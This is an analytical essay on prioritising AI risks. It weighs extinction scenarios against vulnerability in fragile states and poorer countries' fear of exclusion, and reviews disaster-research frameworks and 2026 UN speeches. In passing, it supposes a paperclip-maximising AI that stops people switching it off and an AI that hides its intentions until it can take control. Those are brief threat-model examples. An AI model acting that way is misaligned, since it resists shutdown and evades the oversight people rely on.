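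Fineman's theory is useful for identifying neglected people inside rich countries, but it gives little help in ranking one country's risks against another's. Her remedy is a more responsive state, and she writes mainly about the United States. A fragile state may have neither the money nor the staff to respond, and the theory doesn't make clear who should step in. The pressure-and-release model is more useful for setting global priorities. Fineman's premise is also compatible with putting extinction first, since extinction would leave nobody with an institution to fall back on.

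### "Boring apocalypses"

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply the vocabulary of disaster research to humanity as a whole. They express existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, where "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and exposure is the interface between the two. They think existential risk researchers have concentrated on hazards, especially single events that could kill everyone, and paid too little attention to slow collapses with mundane causes.

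They then sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how people come to have them.

| How it arises | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| By existing (ontological) | Humans need a steady supply of food, water and air | Humans live on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| By failing to act (passive), or through an indirect link | No country has deployed a defence against asteroids | Societies develop AI and synthetic biology for other purposes |
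| By acting carelessly (active), or through a direct link | Computers worldwide use chips with the same security flaws | Cities and farms replace forests |
| On purpose (intentional) | Intelligence agencies keep software flaws secret so as to exploit them | States keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent |

For vulnerabilities, the last three rows correspond to omission, negligence and intention in law. Liu and colleagues further divide the passive and active kinds into built, institutional and cultural ones. A cultural example is the public's habit of dismissing disaster scenarios as something out of the *Terminator* films. The purpose of this sorting is to find where law and policy can help. For example, a parliament can require a company to repair a security flaw, but it can't change the human need for air.

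Liu and colleagues think researchers have focused too narrowly on whether a superintelligent AI would share human values. Far less capable systems could also raise existential risk. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but a dictator could use it to find opponents, and it might weaken deterrence by revealing where a rival hides its nuclear weapons. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda could leave governments too distrustful of one another to cooperate on any large danger. Liu and colleagues also worry that a government might fund some technical safety research, consider the problem solved, and leave the weaknesses in its own institutions alone.

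Liu and colleagues' categories overlap. They treat AI as a hazard in one passage and an indirect exposure in another, and they give "misaligned, 'apocalyptic' AI" as an example of an intended vulnerability, although a developer could easily build such a system by mistake. More important for setting priorities, the "us" in their shorthand is all of humanity. A security flaw in chips used worldwide clearly belongs in the typology, but a shortage of nurses in one small country might not, however many people it would kill in a crisis. They greatly widen the range of causes worth studying, but they do not say whose losses should come first.

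### Existential for whom?

Singh and Vale wrote *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* for the AI Now Institute, an American organisation that studies the social effects of AI. They start from the work of Liu, Lauta and Maas and add that some societies are much more vulnerable and exposed than others. What counts as an existential risk therefore depends on who faces it as well as on the hazard. They conclude that people in the "Global South" already face AI risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that other writers expect from superintelligence.

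Singh and Vale give three groups of examples. Rich countries' armed forces use partly autonomous weapons in the Middle East and Africa, and a UN panel reported that one side in Libya had used weapons able to find targets by themselves. AI could also remove jobs that companies had moved to poorer countries. Singh and Vale cite a press report that use of chat and AI bots had risen from less than 10 percent of the time before COVID-19 to almost 25 percent, and might reach 35 percent by the end of 2021. They are thinking particularly of call centres in the Philippines, and note that poorer countries often lack a safety net for workers who lose their jobs. Finally, AI needs minerals and produces electronic waste, and much of the mining and dumping takes place where environmental rules are weak.

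This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Singh and Vale make. The weapons have killed civilians, and losing a job can ruin a family with no savings. But Singh and Vale offer no estimate of deaths that could be compared with extinction, and none of their examples would kill a whole population or make its recovery impossible. They argue that a future of ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people should count under Bostrom's own category of "flawed realisation", in which humanity develops its technology fully but in a dismal and irremediable way. That reading is fair only if the misery could never be undone.

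Their question about who faces the risk is more persuasive than their examples. A disaster could completely destroy a small nation without endangering humanity as a whole. Counted only by deaths, the loss of a country of 20 million people is 20 million deaths. But some of those who put extinction first also appeal to loyalty to a shared human project, which extinction would end. Similarly, a nation has a language, institutions and a history that its people expect to hand on, so its destruction is worse than the death toll suggests. The argument from the number of future lives applies less easily to a nation, because other people's descendants could make up the numbers.

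### Whose values define the field

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) shifts the focus from the people at risk to the people who define risk. Cremer and Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines the hope that technology will produce "posthuman" beings with better lives, the view that the world improves as total happiness grows, and the priority that strong longtermists give to the far future. Under Bostrom's original definition, they say, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable, fair human life without major technological progress would both count as existential catastrophes.

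Few people seem to hold this combination of views. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. The field's main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors supply a disproportionate share of its funding. The field has also influenced, for example, a report by the UN Secretary-General and a speech by a British prime minister. Cremer and Kemp think it is too risky to give such a small group a privileged say over everyone's fate. They also criticise the field's threat-based models of risk as out of step with disaster research.

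Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Their charge applies much more to some arguments for putting extinction first than to others. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only people now alive and uses the methods American agencies apply to road safety, so it requires no belief in posthuman happiness. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the ethical question of whether that would be bad. They also want surveys and public deliberation to play a larger part in deciding which risks are worth taking. This could change the field's priorities, but not necessarily in favour of fragile states, because people in Lagos may fear extinction as much as people in Oxford do.

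### Hazards that overwhelm every defence

Vulnerability makes the greatest difference when a hazard is survivable. To see why, measure it as the share of people who die once a hazard reaches them. On the EM-DAT figures, about 6 percent of the people affected died in Haiti and 0.02 percent in Chile. (These shares are rough, and Wisner and colleagues avoid counts of people "affected" because definitions vary so much.)

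Suppose that someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills 2 percent of infected people who get good medical care and 20 percent of those who do not. Good care prevents nine deaths in ten. If the pathogen kills 90 percent with care and 99 percent without it, care prevents only one death in eleven. If it kills everyone it infects, vulnerability is 100 percent in every country, and medical care cannot lower it. The formula *R* = *H* × *V* obscures this because it makes vulnerability look like something a government can reduce however severe the hazard is.

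Disaster researchers know about this limit. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from Lake Nyos in Cameroon and killed 1,700 people in nearby villages as they slept. Wisner and colleagues say that rich and poor suffered equally. They also think the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed with little apparent distinction between social groups, and they exclude mass extinctions from their book. Liu and colleagues also concede that a few hazards are so enormous that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. One example is a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. An AI system that set out to kill everyone and had the means would surely be another.

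The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty wrote of climate change that "there are no lifeboats here for the rich and privileged". Malm thinks this is true only in the very long run. If the planet warmed by 6 or 8 or 12 degrees, the richest would die too, but poor people would have died long before, while governments could still slow the warming. When storm Ida hit New York, one of the richest cities in the world, in 2021, 11 of the 13 people who died lived in basement apartments.

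Whether this reply works for AI depends on how suddenly the danger arrives. If AI does more damage each year, through worse attacks and larger failures, poorer people will probably suffer first, and helping them early will save many lives. Their losses would also warn everyone else. But Malm himself contrasts global heating with a sudden asteroid strike. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could take control would be much more like the asteroid, and there might be no early stage in which the poor died first.

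Uncertainty about the hazards gives another reason to start from vulnerability. Hammer and colleagues point out that reducing vulnerability can also help against hazards nobody has identified. This matters for AI because few people can say with confidence which failures to expect. Trained staff, spare equipment and paper records are useful in a cyberattack, a software fault or a flood, and in ordinary times too. Wisner and colleagues begin *At Risk* by saying that violence, illness and hunger kill far more people than disasters do. They want policies that prepare people for hazards and also improve their ordinary lives. A clinic will treat patients whether or not rogue AI is a real danger, while money spent on a safeguard against it may achieve nothing if the danger never existed.

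Neither reply solves the problem of hazards that no one could survive. Liu and colleagues accept that people can deal with such a hazard only by tackling it directly. For AI, that would mean working on frontier models and the companies that build them, where those who put extinction first already want to spend money.

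## The case that local breakdown and global catastrophe are one problem

In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, the foreign policy specialist Heather Ashby argues that governments should deal with existential and everyday AI risks together. She rejects the idea that limited resources force a choice between them. People who put extinction first and people who start from vulnerability usually share that idea, assuming that money spent on one danger is lost to the other.

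A finance minister who agreed with her would still have only one budget. The view is more useful if the two dangers are connected, because a dollar spent on one may then also reduce the other. Local breakdowns might weaken the world until it collapses, or a single breakdown might spread. The same frontier models might also cause both kinds of disaster, even if neither led to the other.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

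The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a detailed case that smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe. She calls a risk decisive if the catastrophe would come as an abrupt, large-scale event. The stock example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent AI that destroys humanity to get raw material for paperclips and to stop anyone switching it off. A risk is accumulative if many less severe disruptions wear down societies' ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She notes that Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which rules out the slower route.

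Her scenario is set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life, from city services to refrigerators. Five kinds of harm have been growing for years: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with a loss of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The table shows what each harm contributes.

| What has built up by 2040 | Its part in the collapse |
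|---|---|
| Manipulation: deepfakes and personalised propaganda | Divides people and hinders efforts to restore order |
| Insecurity: AI-run networks of hijacked household devices | Cyberattacks grow until one blacks out three continents |
| Insecurity: pathogens that small laboratories design with AI | None; no outbreak occurs |
| Surveillance and lost trust | Adds to the dysfunction, but causes no separate event |
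| Economic destabilisation: nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs gone, unstable AI trading, rival American and Chinese blocs | Markets crash, and protests and riots follow |
| Infringement of rights: routine breaches of privacy, self-censorship | Adds to the dysfunction, but causes no separate event |

Small errors in AI systems now grow into failures in hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts become larger wars, and the world may never recover.

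Distrust turns a blackout into lasting disorder, because people no longer believe the officials trying to restore services. Disorder at home then keeps governments from helping one another. If the harms didn't combine in these two ways, engineers might restore power after a terrible few weeks.

The collapse happens only after the accumulated damage crosses a critical threshold, beyond which even a modest shock sets off failures that reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers set this threshold using risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and constant monitoring, but she leaves its value to later work. Without one, a person living in 2035 could not tell whether the world was close to the threshold. The shock in her scenario, a simultaneous blackout on three continents, is also far from modest. It would be a disaster even in a healthy world, so the scenario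 gives little idea of how much the earlier damage matters. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, uses "decisive" for rapid systemic failures with a clear trigger, though it acknowledges that the underlying vulnerability builds up beforehand. Her blackout might well count as decisive in that sense.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes matters worse. In real societies, people notice what is happening and organise, opponents organise against them, and governments change course, but the scenario includes little resistance to the slide towards catastrophe. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of rising fragility shows local recoveries. She also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though their resistance only brings more of it. Jedlička does not think opposition would necessarily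 calm things down. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. His objection makes her particular sequence less likely, but it does not rule out many other paths to catastrophe.

Slow harms may still get too little attention. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a paper on the effects of talking to AI systems every day, points out that people can picture a single catastrophe more easily than a harm that builds up over many conversations. That is a good reason to monitor slow harms, but it isn't evidence that they end in collapse. The paper describes its own scenario as an illustration.

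### Failure, spread and failed repair

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, offer a simpler way to tell a local breakdown from a global one. They divide a catastrophe into three parts:

- A critical system fails. This is any system whose disruption beyond a certain limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form.
- The failure spreads around the world. It may travel by air or water, through something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm, or along human networks such as air routes and the internet.
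- People fail to prevent the damage or to limit it.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to write a worm that disables the controllers in electricity substations. The critical system is the power supply, on which water pumps, vaccine refrigerators and hospitals depend. The failure spreads because 90 countries bought the same controllers and the worm copies itself from one utility to the next. Repair fails because the manufacturer ignored a warning about the flaw, the utilities let go of the engineers who could restart a grid by hand, and the world has only enough spare controllers for a few countries.

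The same worm would cause a regional disaster if only three countries had bought those controllers, and it might cause no harm if the manufacturer had acted on the warning. Avin and colleagues say that a regional failure of a critical system, such as a failed harvest, would usually fall far short of a global catastrophe. Anyone who claims that local breakdown and global catastrophe are one problem therefore has to explain how the failure spreads.

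They also cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of failed prevention. Before the accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had the job of promoting nuclear technology. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed and also decides whether their models are safe would have much the same conflict of interest.

### What could carry a collapse abroad

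States have failed many times, and most of the damage has stayed in the region. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991. War and famine killed a great many Somalis, refugees fled to Kenya and Ethiopia, and pirates later attacked ships in the Indian Ocean, but nothing like a global catastrophe followed.

Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. But COVID-19 is a poor guide to how a failed state could affect the rest of the world. It was first identified in China, which is not a failed state, and the virus spread by copying itself, which a failing government does not do. It reached practically every country and still killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

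Failures also tend to spread from large economies to fragile states, which weakens her argument. A fragile state usually has a small economy and few systems that other countries rely on. If a large American cloud provider failed, offices in Lusaka might notice within minutes, while people in Virginia might never hear of a failure in Lusaka. In the 2040 scenario, the collapse begins with major power grids, and small countries are mainly bystanders that have to join one of the two blocs. A reader convinced by the scenario might reasonably spend the money on grids in Europe, China and the United States.

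Some breakdowns in weak states could harm other countries, though. An engineered pathogen might circulate for weeks in a country that has no laboratory able to identify it. A civil war might draw in nuclear powers on opposite sides. Some fragile states also lie beside important shipping lanes, and in 2021 one container ship stuck in the Suez Canal held up billions of dollars of trade. These risks are a stronger reason to help countries with particular weaknesses than to help fragile states in general.

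Even a small chance of escalation could change priorities. In the earlier worked example, if the chance of extinction was 1 in 100, spending $1 billion on AI safety saved 82,000 lives in expectation, while spending it on the regional disaster saved 20,000. Suppose the regional programme also cuts by a tenth the chance that the disaster escalates into a catastrophe that kills 820 million people, a tenth of humanity. The two programmes then save the same number of lives in expectation if about 1 in 130 such disasters would escalate.

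We cannot tell from history whether the true figure is higher or lower. Even if 1 collapse in 130 went global, there would be a nearly even chance that none of 100 collapses did. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would also fit the record, and the regional programme would then save only about 80 more lives.

### Why poorer countries might fear extreme AI

Even if no local breakdown spreads, poorer countries have reason to worry about the most powerful AI. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) consider systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work, which they expected in five to ten years. They describe six dangers, most of which depend on weaknesses these countries already have.

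Companies could automate factories as well as call centres, so countries that rely on cheap labour would lose that advantage. Foreign powers could supply autonomous weapons to armed groups, as outside powers have reportedly sent drones to the warring sides in Sudan. A dictator could set AI agents to watch dissidents indefinitely, and these agents would be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order out of conscience. Courts and data protection laws in these countries are often too weak to stop him. Manipulation may work better where people trust AI more, as surveys suggest they do in Brazil, India and South Africa. Models trained mostly on Western material could push other cultures aside.

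The last danger is mass death, possibly including human extinction, from AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. Abungu and colleagues think deaths in the "Global South" would be particularly unjust if they came from technology that mainly benefited richer countries. They also argue that extinction would violate the traditions of many ethnic communities there, which include care for future generations.

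Governments in these countries can do little about such systems at home. People can get around a national ban with a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from, and the data centres may be in another country. According to the paper, no regulator in the "Global South" was known at the time to have investigated how anyone was using AI. The paper therefore calls for governments to act while companies are still developing the technology, by setting up expert groups on highly capable AI and forming coalitions to press the companies and Western governments.

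The paper is better at explaining why these countries would suffer than at showing how likely the dangers are, since it relies heavily on forecasts. Most of the dangers would deserve attention even if extinction were impossible. But both they and the risk of extinction come from frontier models, so a minister in Nairobi and an extinction researcher in Oxford could both demand that companies prove they can control such systems before building them. The two might still disagree about how to spend the next million dollars.

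### Countries with some leverage

Some countries outside the main AI powers may be able to do more than make demands. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that India, Singapore, Brazil and others could affect whether anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous AI. They wrote the paper for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety.

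One is computing power. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, the best ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of data centres there. If someone trained a dangerous model on machines in India, Indian rules would apply. The government could make operators report large training runs, check who was renting the machines, and require a pause if a model showed dangerous abilities.

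Companies also depend on workers in poorer countries to judge and label the material that teaches models how to behave. Sama, an American contractor, reportedly paid labellers in Kenya 13 to 16 dollars a day. This dependence is a source of influence, but the authors recognise that it could shrink if AI systems take over the feedback. Developers in India or Singapore could also retrain freely available models into more dangerous ones, so their governments might require risk assessments before release. Finally, poorer countries have changed international institutions by acting together. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, secured consensus decision-making at the UN's trade and development conference.

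Abungu, Malonza and Adan concede that American regulation would probably remain the main control on American companies. Their examples are also among the strongest countries they could have chosen, unlike Tuvalu, which has a vote at the UN but no supercomputer. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, and the 2024 paper, which Abungu co-wrote, leaves it out of the "Global South".

A dangerous model trained in a lightly regulated country is a more convincing example of a local weakness with global consequences than a collapsed state, which would struggle to keep a large data centre running.

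### Policies that serve both aims, and policies that do not

| Policy | Effect on a disaster in a weak state | Effect on global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Repair flaws in software that many countries use | Prevents outages | Closes a route by which failures spread |
| Equip laboratories to identify new diseases | Detects ordinary outbreaks sooner | May help contain an engineered pathogen |
| Inspect large training runs wherever they take place | Little direct effect | Makes dangerous models harder to build unnoticed |
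| Keep a paper backup of one country's customs records | Keeps the port open | Practically none |
| Study how to control superintelligent AI | Little direct effect | May prevent a decisive catastrophe |
| Restrict access to the most powerful models | Fewer attacks, but also fewer useful tools | Fewer people can misuse them |

Software repairs and disease laboratories serve both aims, and governments that disagree about extinction could pay for them together. But Avin and colleagues warn that a measure does not deserve priority just because it helps against several risks. Its cost, its effectiveness and the likelihood of each danger also matter. A laboratory that helps a little against two dangers may save fewer lives than a programme that works well against one.

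The slow and sudden routes to catastrophe also require work in different places. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. Much of the remedy lies outside the AI companies, in how societies adopt AI and whether they meet people's basic needs, but income support would be useless against a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh proposes central international oversight of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear controls, and a network of bodies that watch separate sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She also wants safety researchers to give equal attention to how social harms build up. Her argument is a good reason to give this some attention, but it doesn't show that half is the right share.

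Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert groups to concentrate on highly capable AI, in countries where they say AI expertise is scarce. If only two people in a government understand its customs software and one of them joins such a group, the port becomes less safe.

The hardest choice is how much to restrict powerful models. Abungu, Malonza and Adan worry that governments will come to see highly capable AI as crucial to development and will then support weaker international rules and looser labour and privacy laws at home. They suggest training conferences to teach officials about the risks. But an official who understood the risks might still want the technology for farms, clinics and schools. A rule that delayed powerful models would lower the risk of catastrophe but also delay those uses, and the official would still have to decide how long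 a delay to accept.

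## The case that exclusion from AI is the greater danger

Many governments of poorer countries would accept hardly any delay to AI. They expect a great deal from it, and their main worry is that the gains will go elsewhere, under rules that others write. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, begins with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

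Governments that hold this view want access to the technology, including chips, models, trained people and the money to pay for them, and a say in the rules. A country can have either without the other. It could rent an excellent American model but have no influence over the model's restrictions, or help write the rules but be unable to afford the model.

### What governments told the United Nations in 2026

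The bluntest statement came from Nigeria's Vice-President, Kashim Shettima, who refused at the General Assembly on 24 September 2026 "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". In the full text, published by Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), he compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust and invited the world to work with young Nigerians on useful applications. The comparison suits deliberate misuse, but it is less apt for software that fails by accident. Because a knife has no aims, the comparison does not fit an AI system that pursues its own.

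Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was much closer to the people Shettima called paranoid. He told the Security Council that week that humans must stay in control at every stage of AI development and must limit the speed and nature of future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). But he objected to letting a few countries decide for everyone. If they set the pace and hold the others back with restrictions, he argued, existing gaps will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. Because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he wanted the decisions made in UN forums open to every country, and said they "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Pakistan is also working outside the UN, as a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation,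 which China initiated.

Others spoke mainly about access. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". Bangladesh's prime minister used almost the same words and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Suminwa also backed a proposed fund for capacity-building, which usually means training people and getting them computers and data. In July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Switzerland, Senegal's digital minister, Samba Diouf, had presented cooperation on AI skills and resources as indispensable for narrowing digital divides (allAfrica, *Sénégal*, 2026).

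Such a fund could increase coping capacity if it trains engineers to keep a port's software running, or increase exposure if it buys a chatbot to replace the port's clerks.

Governments that want a say in the rules also disagree about how many rules there should be. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a technology that affects every state should have rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". (The World Bank classes Barbados as high-income, but with fewer than 300,000 people it has about as little influence over AI companies as a poor country.) President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, instead defended each nation's right to shape its own "ecosystem", with its own models and strategy for using them. President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability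 to companies that operate AI agents.

These positions would conflict in practice. Suppose a company in India trained a model that criminals then used to attack banks in Barbados. Mottley's principle would have given Barbados some say in the rules for training that model, while Jaishankar's would have left those rules to India. Both countries object to decisions made in Washington or Beijing, but a small island has as much reason to worry about decisions made in New Delhi.

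India had sounded more interested in common rules a year earlier. George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, called on India's behalf for governance and standards that address risks, build trust and take account of interdependence across borders. He was speaking in a debate on AI and security, while Jaishankar was giving a general address, so the change may be one of emphasis. Nigeria's tone changed too. In 2025, according to a United Nations summary, Shettima said that AI must stand for "Africa Included", which is a request to take part, but a year later he was rejecting other people's fears.

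### An old grievance and a small part of the speech

Much of this is an older complaint applied to a new technology. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reports that several leaders of French-speaking African countries said the international order distributes power, wealth and the right to set rules unequally, and that they applied this complaint to the Security Council, natural resources and AI alike. Before he mentioned AI, Shettima demanded at least two permanent Security Council seats for Africa, arguing that the world of 2026 "cannot remain captive to the distribution of power in 1945". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, tied his demand for an African role in AI rules to the continent's minerals.

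Congo has the most to bargain with. It is the world's largest producer of cobalt, and Suminwa brought her mining minister to New York, as allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reports. She linked cobalt and other critical minerals to the infrastructure that AI needs. But mineral supplies are poorly suited to influencing how a Californian company tests its models, and a government short of money may prefer to trade them for a refinery.

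Speeches like these also give a rough idea of how much AI matters to a government compared with its other concerns. AI and climate policy each take up two of the first fifteen numbered paragraphs of Nigeria's statement. Shettima also called inadequate finance one of the greatest obstacles to development, and warned that cyberattacks exploit the gaps between national responses, without connecting them to AI. Dar spoke about AI in detail, but at a meeting about AI. When his prime minister addressed the General Assembly, Geo News' *Five key takeaways from PM Shehbaz's UNGA speech* (2026) listed regional security, India, terrorism, Gaza and climate change. It is fair to say that these governments rank exclusion above other AI dangers, but not that they rank it above war or debt.

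### What exclusion could cost

Disaster researchers use "hazard" to mean an event that happens at a particular time, so exclusion from AI does not count as one. It does affect the other components of risk, some for the better and some for the worse. A country without AI has fewer tools for spotting an outbreak or repairing a network, which lowers its coping capacity. It also has fewer AI systems that can fail, which lowers its exposure. The neighbouring country in the opening example was excluded from modern software and still cleared cargo on paper, so the attack did not harm it.

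But staying out of AI protects a country only from failures of its own systems. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) describes several harms that come from abroad or need very little local technology. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots inflamed ethnic tension. An industry association counts almost two million digital workers in Kenya, and many could lose work if foreign companies automate the tasks they now outsource. A country could therefore miss most of AI's benefits and still suffer a good share of its harms, which is the best reason to treat exclusion as a danger in its own right.

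Whether exclusion is the greater danger depends partly on how much harm a delay does. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule keeps useful medical AI out of countries with a billion inhabitants for one year, and that the tools would have prevented one death a year for every 10,000 people. The delay would lead to 100,000 deaths. In the earlier worked example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction over a decade came to 8.2 million expected deaths, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it removed more than about 1.2 percent of that risk. For a minister who counted only deaths in poorer countries, the threshold would be a little under 2 percent. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 100, a tenth of those reductions would be enough.

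Nobody knows whether a year's delay would achieve anything like that. The harm from the delay is equally uncertain, and could be close to zero, because clinics would keep the models they already had if a rule held back only the most powerful new ones. The argument about exclusion therefore depends heavily on how a safety rule is designed.

### Compute thresholds as barriers to entry

Some safety rules apply to a model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power, or compute, to train it. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) trace how such thresholds came to dominate American policy. Officials were worried about weapons and cyberattacks, but they focused on compute because inspectors can count chips, while intentions and effects are hard to measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In January 2025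 the US Commerce Department went further by sorting countries into tiers. Trusted allies would have easy access to advanced chips and models, countries of concern would have none, and the rest would get quotas.

Gupta and Reddie think chip quotas and compliance costs keep poorer countries out of AI. The quotas depend on a country's alliances and place in the supply chain, regardless of how it plans to use the chips. Compliance requires secure facilities and staff to deal with evaluators, which a large company can afford but a small laboratory often cannot. They conclude that security for rich countries turns into "enforced technological underdevelopment" for others, which have to rent software and computing from the leading companies.

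A reporting threshold barely affects most developers in poorer countries. Suppose a university in Accra had 1,000 high-end chips, each carrying out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. They would have to run without a break for nearly eight years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. A high threshold spares small developers by design, and lowering it to catch more of the dangerous models would also bring more small developers under the rules. A quota on chips, by contrast, would restrict a hospital network in the same way as a weapons laboratory.

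Even so, quotas cannot explain much of the present gap. The Commerce Department announced within four months that it would rescind the tier system, saying that it burdened American industry and damaged diplomatic relations. Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 percent of its data centres, and they blame the cost of computing and weak infrastructure. Gupta and Reddie name no African or Asian project that a threshold stopped. Dar's warning is sounder as a forecast than as a description. If governments agree to slow frontier AI, they will need some way of deciding who may build it, and the countries that already can will have the most influence over the answer. (In December 2025 the US government approved sales of powerful chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A poor country has no comparable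 market to offer.)

Thresholds also miss many of the tools that threaten people in poorer countries now. Ukrainian forces use small AI models on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip. Companies sell governments in Africa, south-east Asia and Latin America surveillance systems that need no language model. A quota could thus hold a country back while giving it little protection. Gupta and Reddie would rather judge systems by what they can do, using regularly updated tests of dangerous abilities. Such tests would target the danger better, but they might not be easier on newcomers. A start-up in Nairobi would probably find it simpler to report how many chips it had used than to prove that its model could not help an attacker.

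### What African governments write and what they say

Governments' speeches at the UN are addressed to other governments. Iluobe and Selvan looked for a broader picture in two sets of material. The first consists of 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, issued by ten African states and the African Union. The second contains the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries, together with the African Union's own strategy. (Their introduction gives the number as twelve.)

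They divide AI safety into near-term risks, which they call "proximate", and structural ones. Near-term risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, biased algorithms, intrusive surveillance and cybercrime. Structural risks grow with the technology and include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic accountability, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

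Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full because the texts were too few and too varied for a computer to sort by topic. They rated the strategies for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and depth, meaning how specific a strategy is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted the speakers into three groups: Development Champions, who present AI as an engine of growth and say little about risk; Governance Advocates, who stress ethics and regulation; and Strategic Balancers, who combine the two.

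All thirteen national strategies placed a high emphasis on development, but their attention to safety varied far more. The table shows this variation for the nine countries and one organisation that appear in both sets.

| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and press releases | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
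| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |

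Senegal, Egypt, Benin and Mauritania appear only among the strategies, and all four rate low on safety. Uganda appears only among the speakers and also rates low.

The difference between the two columns bears directly on the UN statements, though Iluobe and Selvan do not dwell on it. In four of the nine countries, leaders say less about safety than their own strategies do, and only in South Africa do they say more. Nigeria's strategy contains a formal framework for assessing risk and sorts risks into categories, so Shettima's line about paranoia is a poor guide to the country's policy. Governments seem to say less about safety when they want investment or influence over international decisions, and a speech to the General Assembly is a chance to seek both.

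Where governments did discuss risk, they focused overwhelmingly on near-term harms such as disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found structural risks largely absent from both sets, and think one reason is that these risks are harder to legislate on. Deepfakes have identifiable victims, fit existing laws and embarrass politicians personally, whereas dependence on foreign technology is diffuse.

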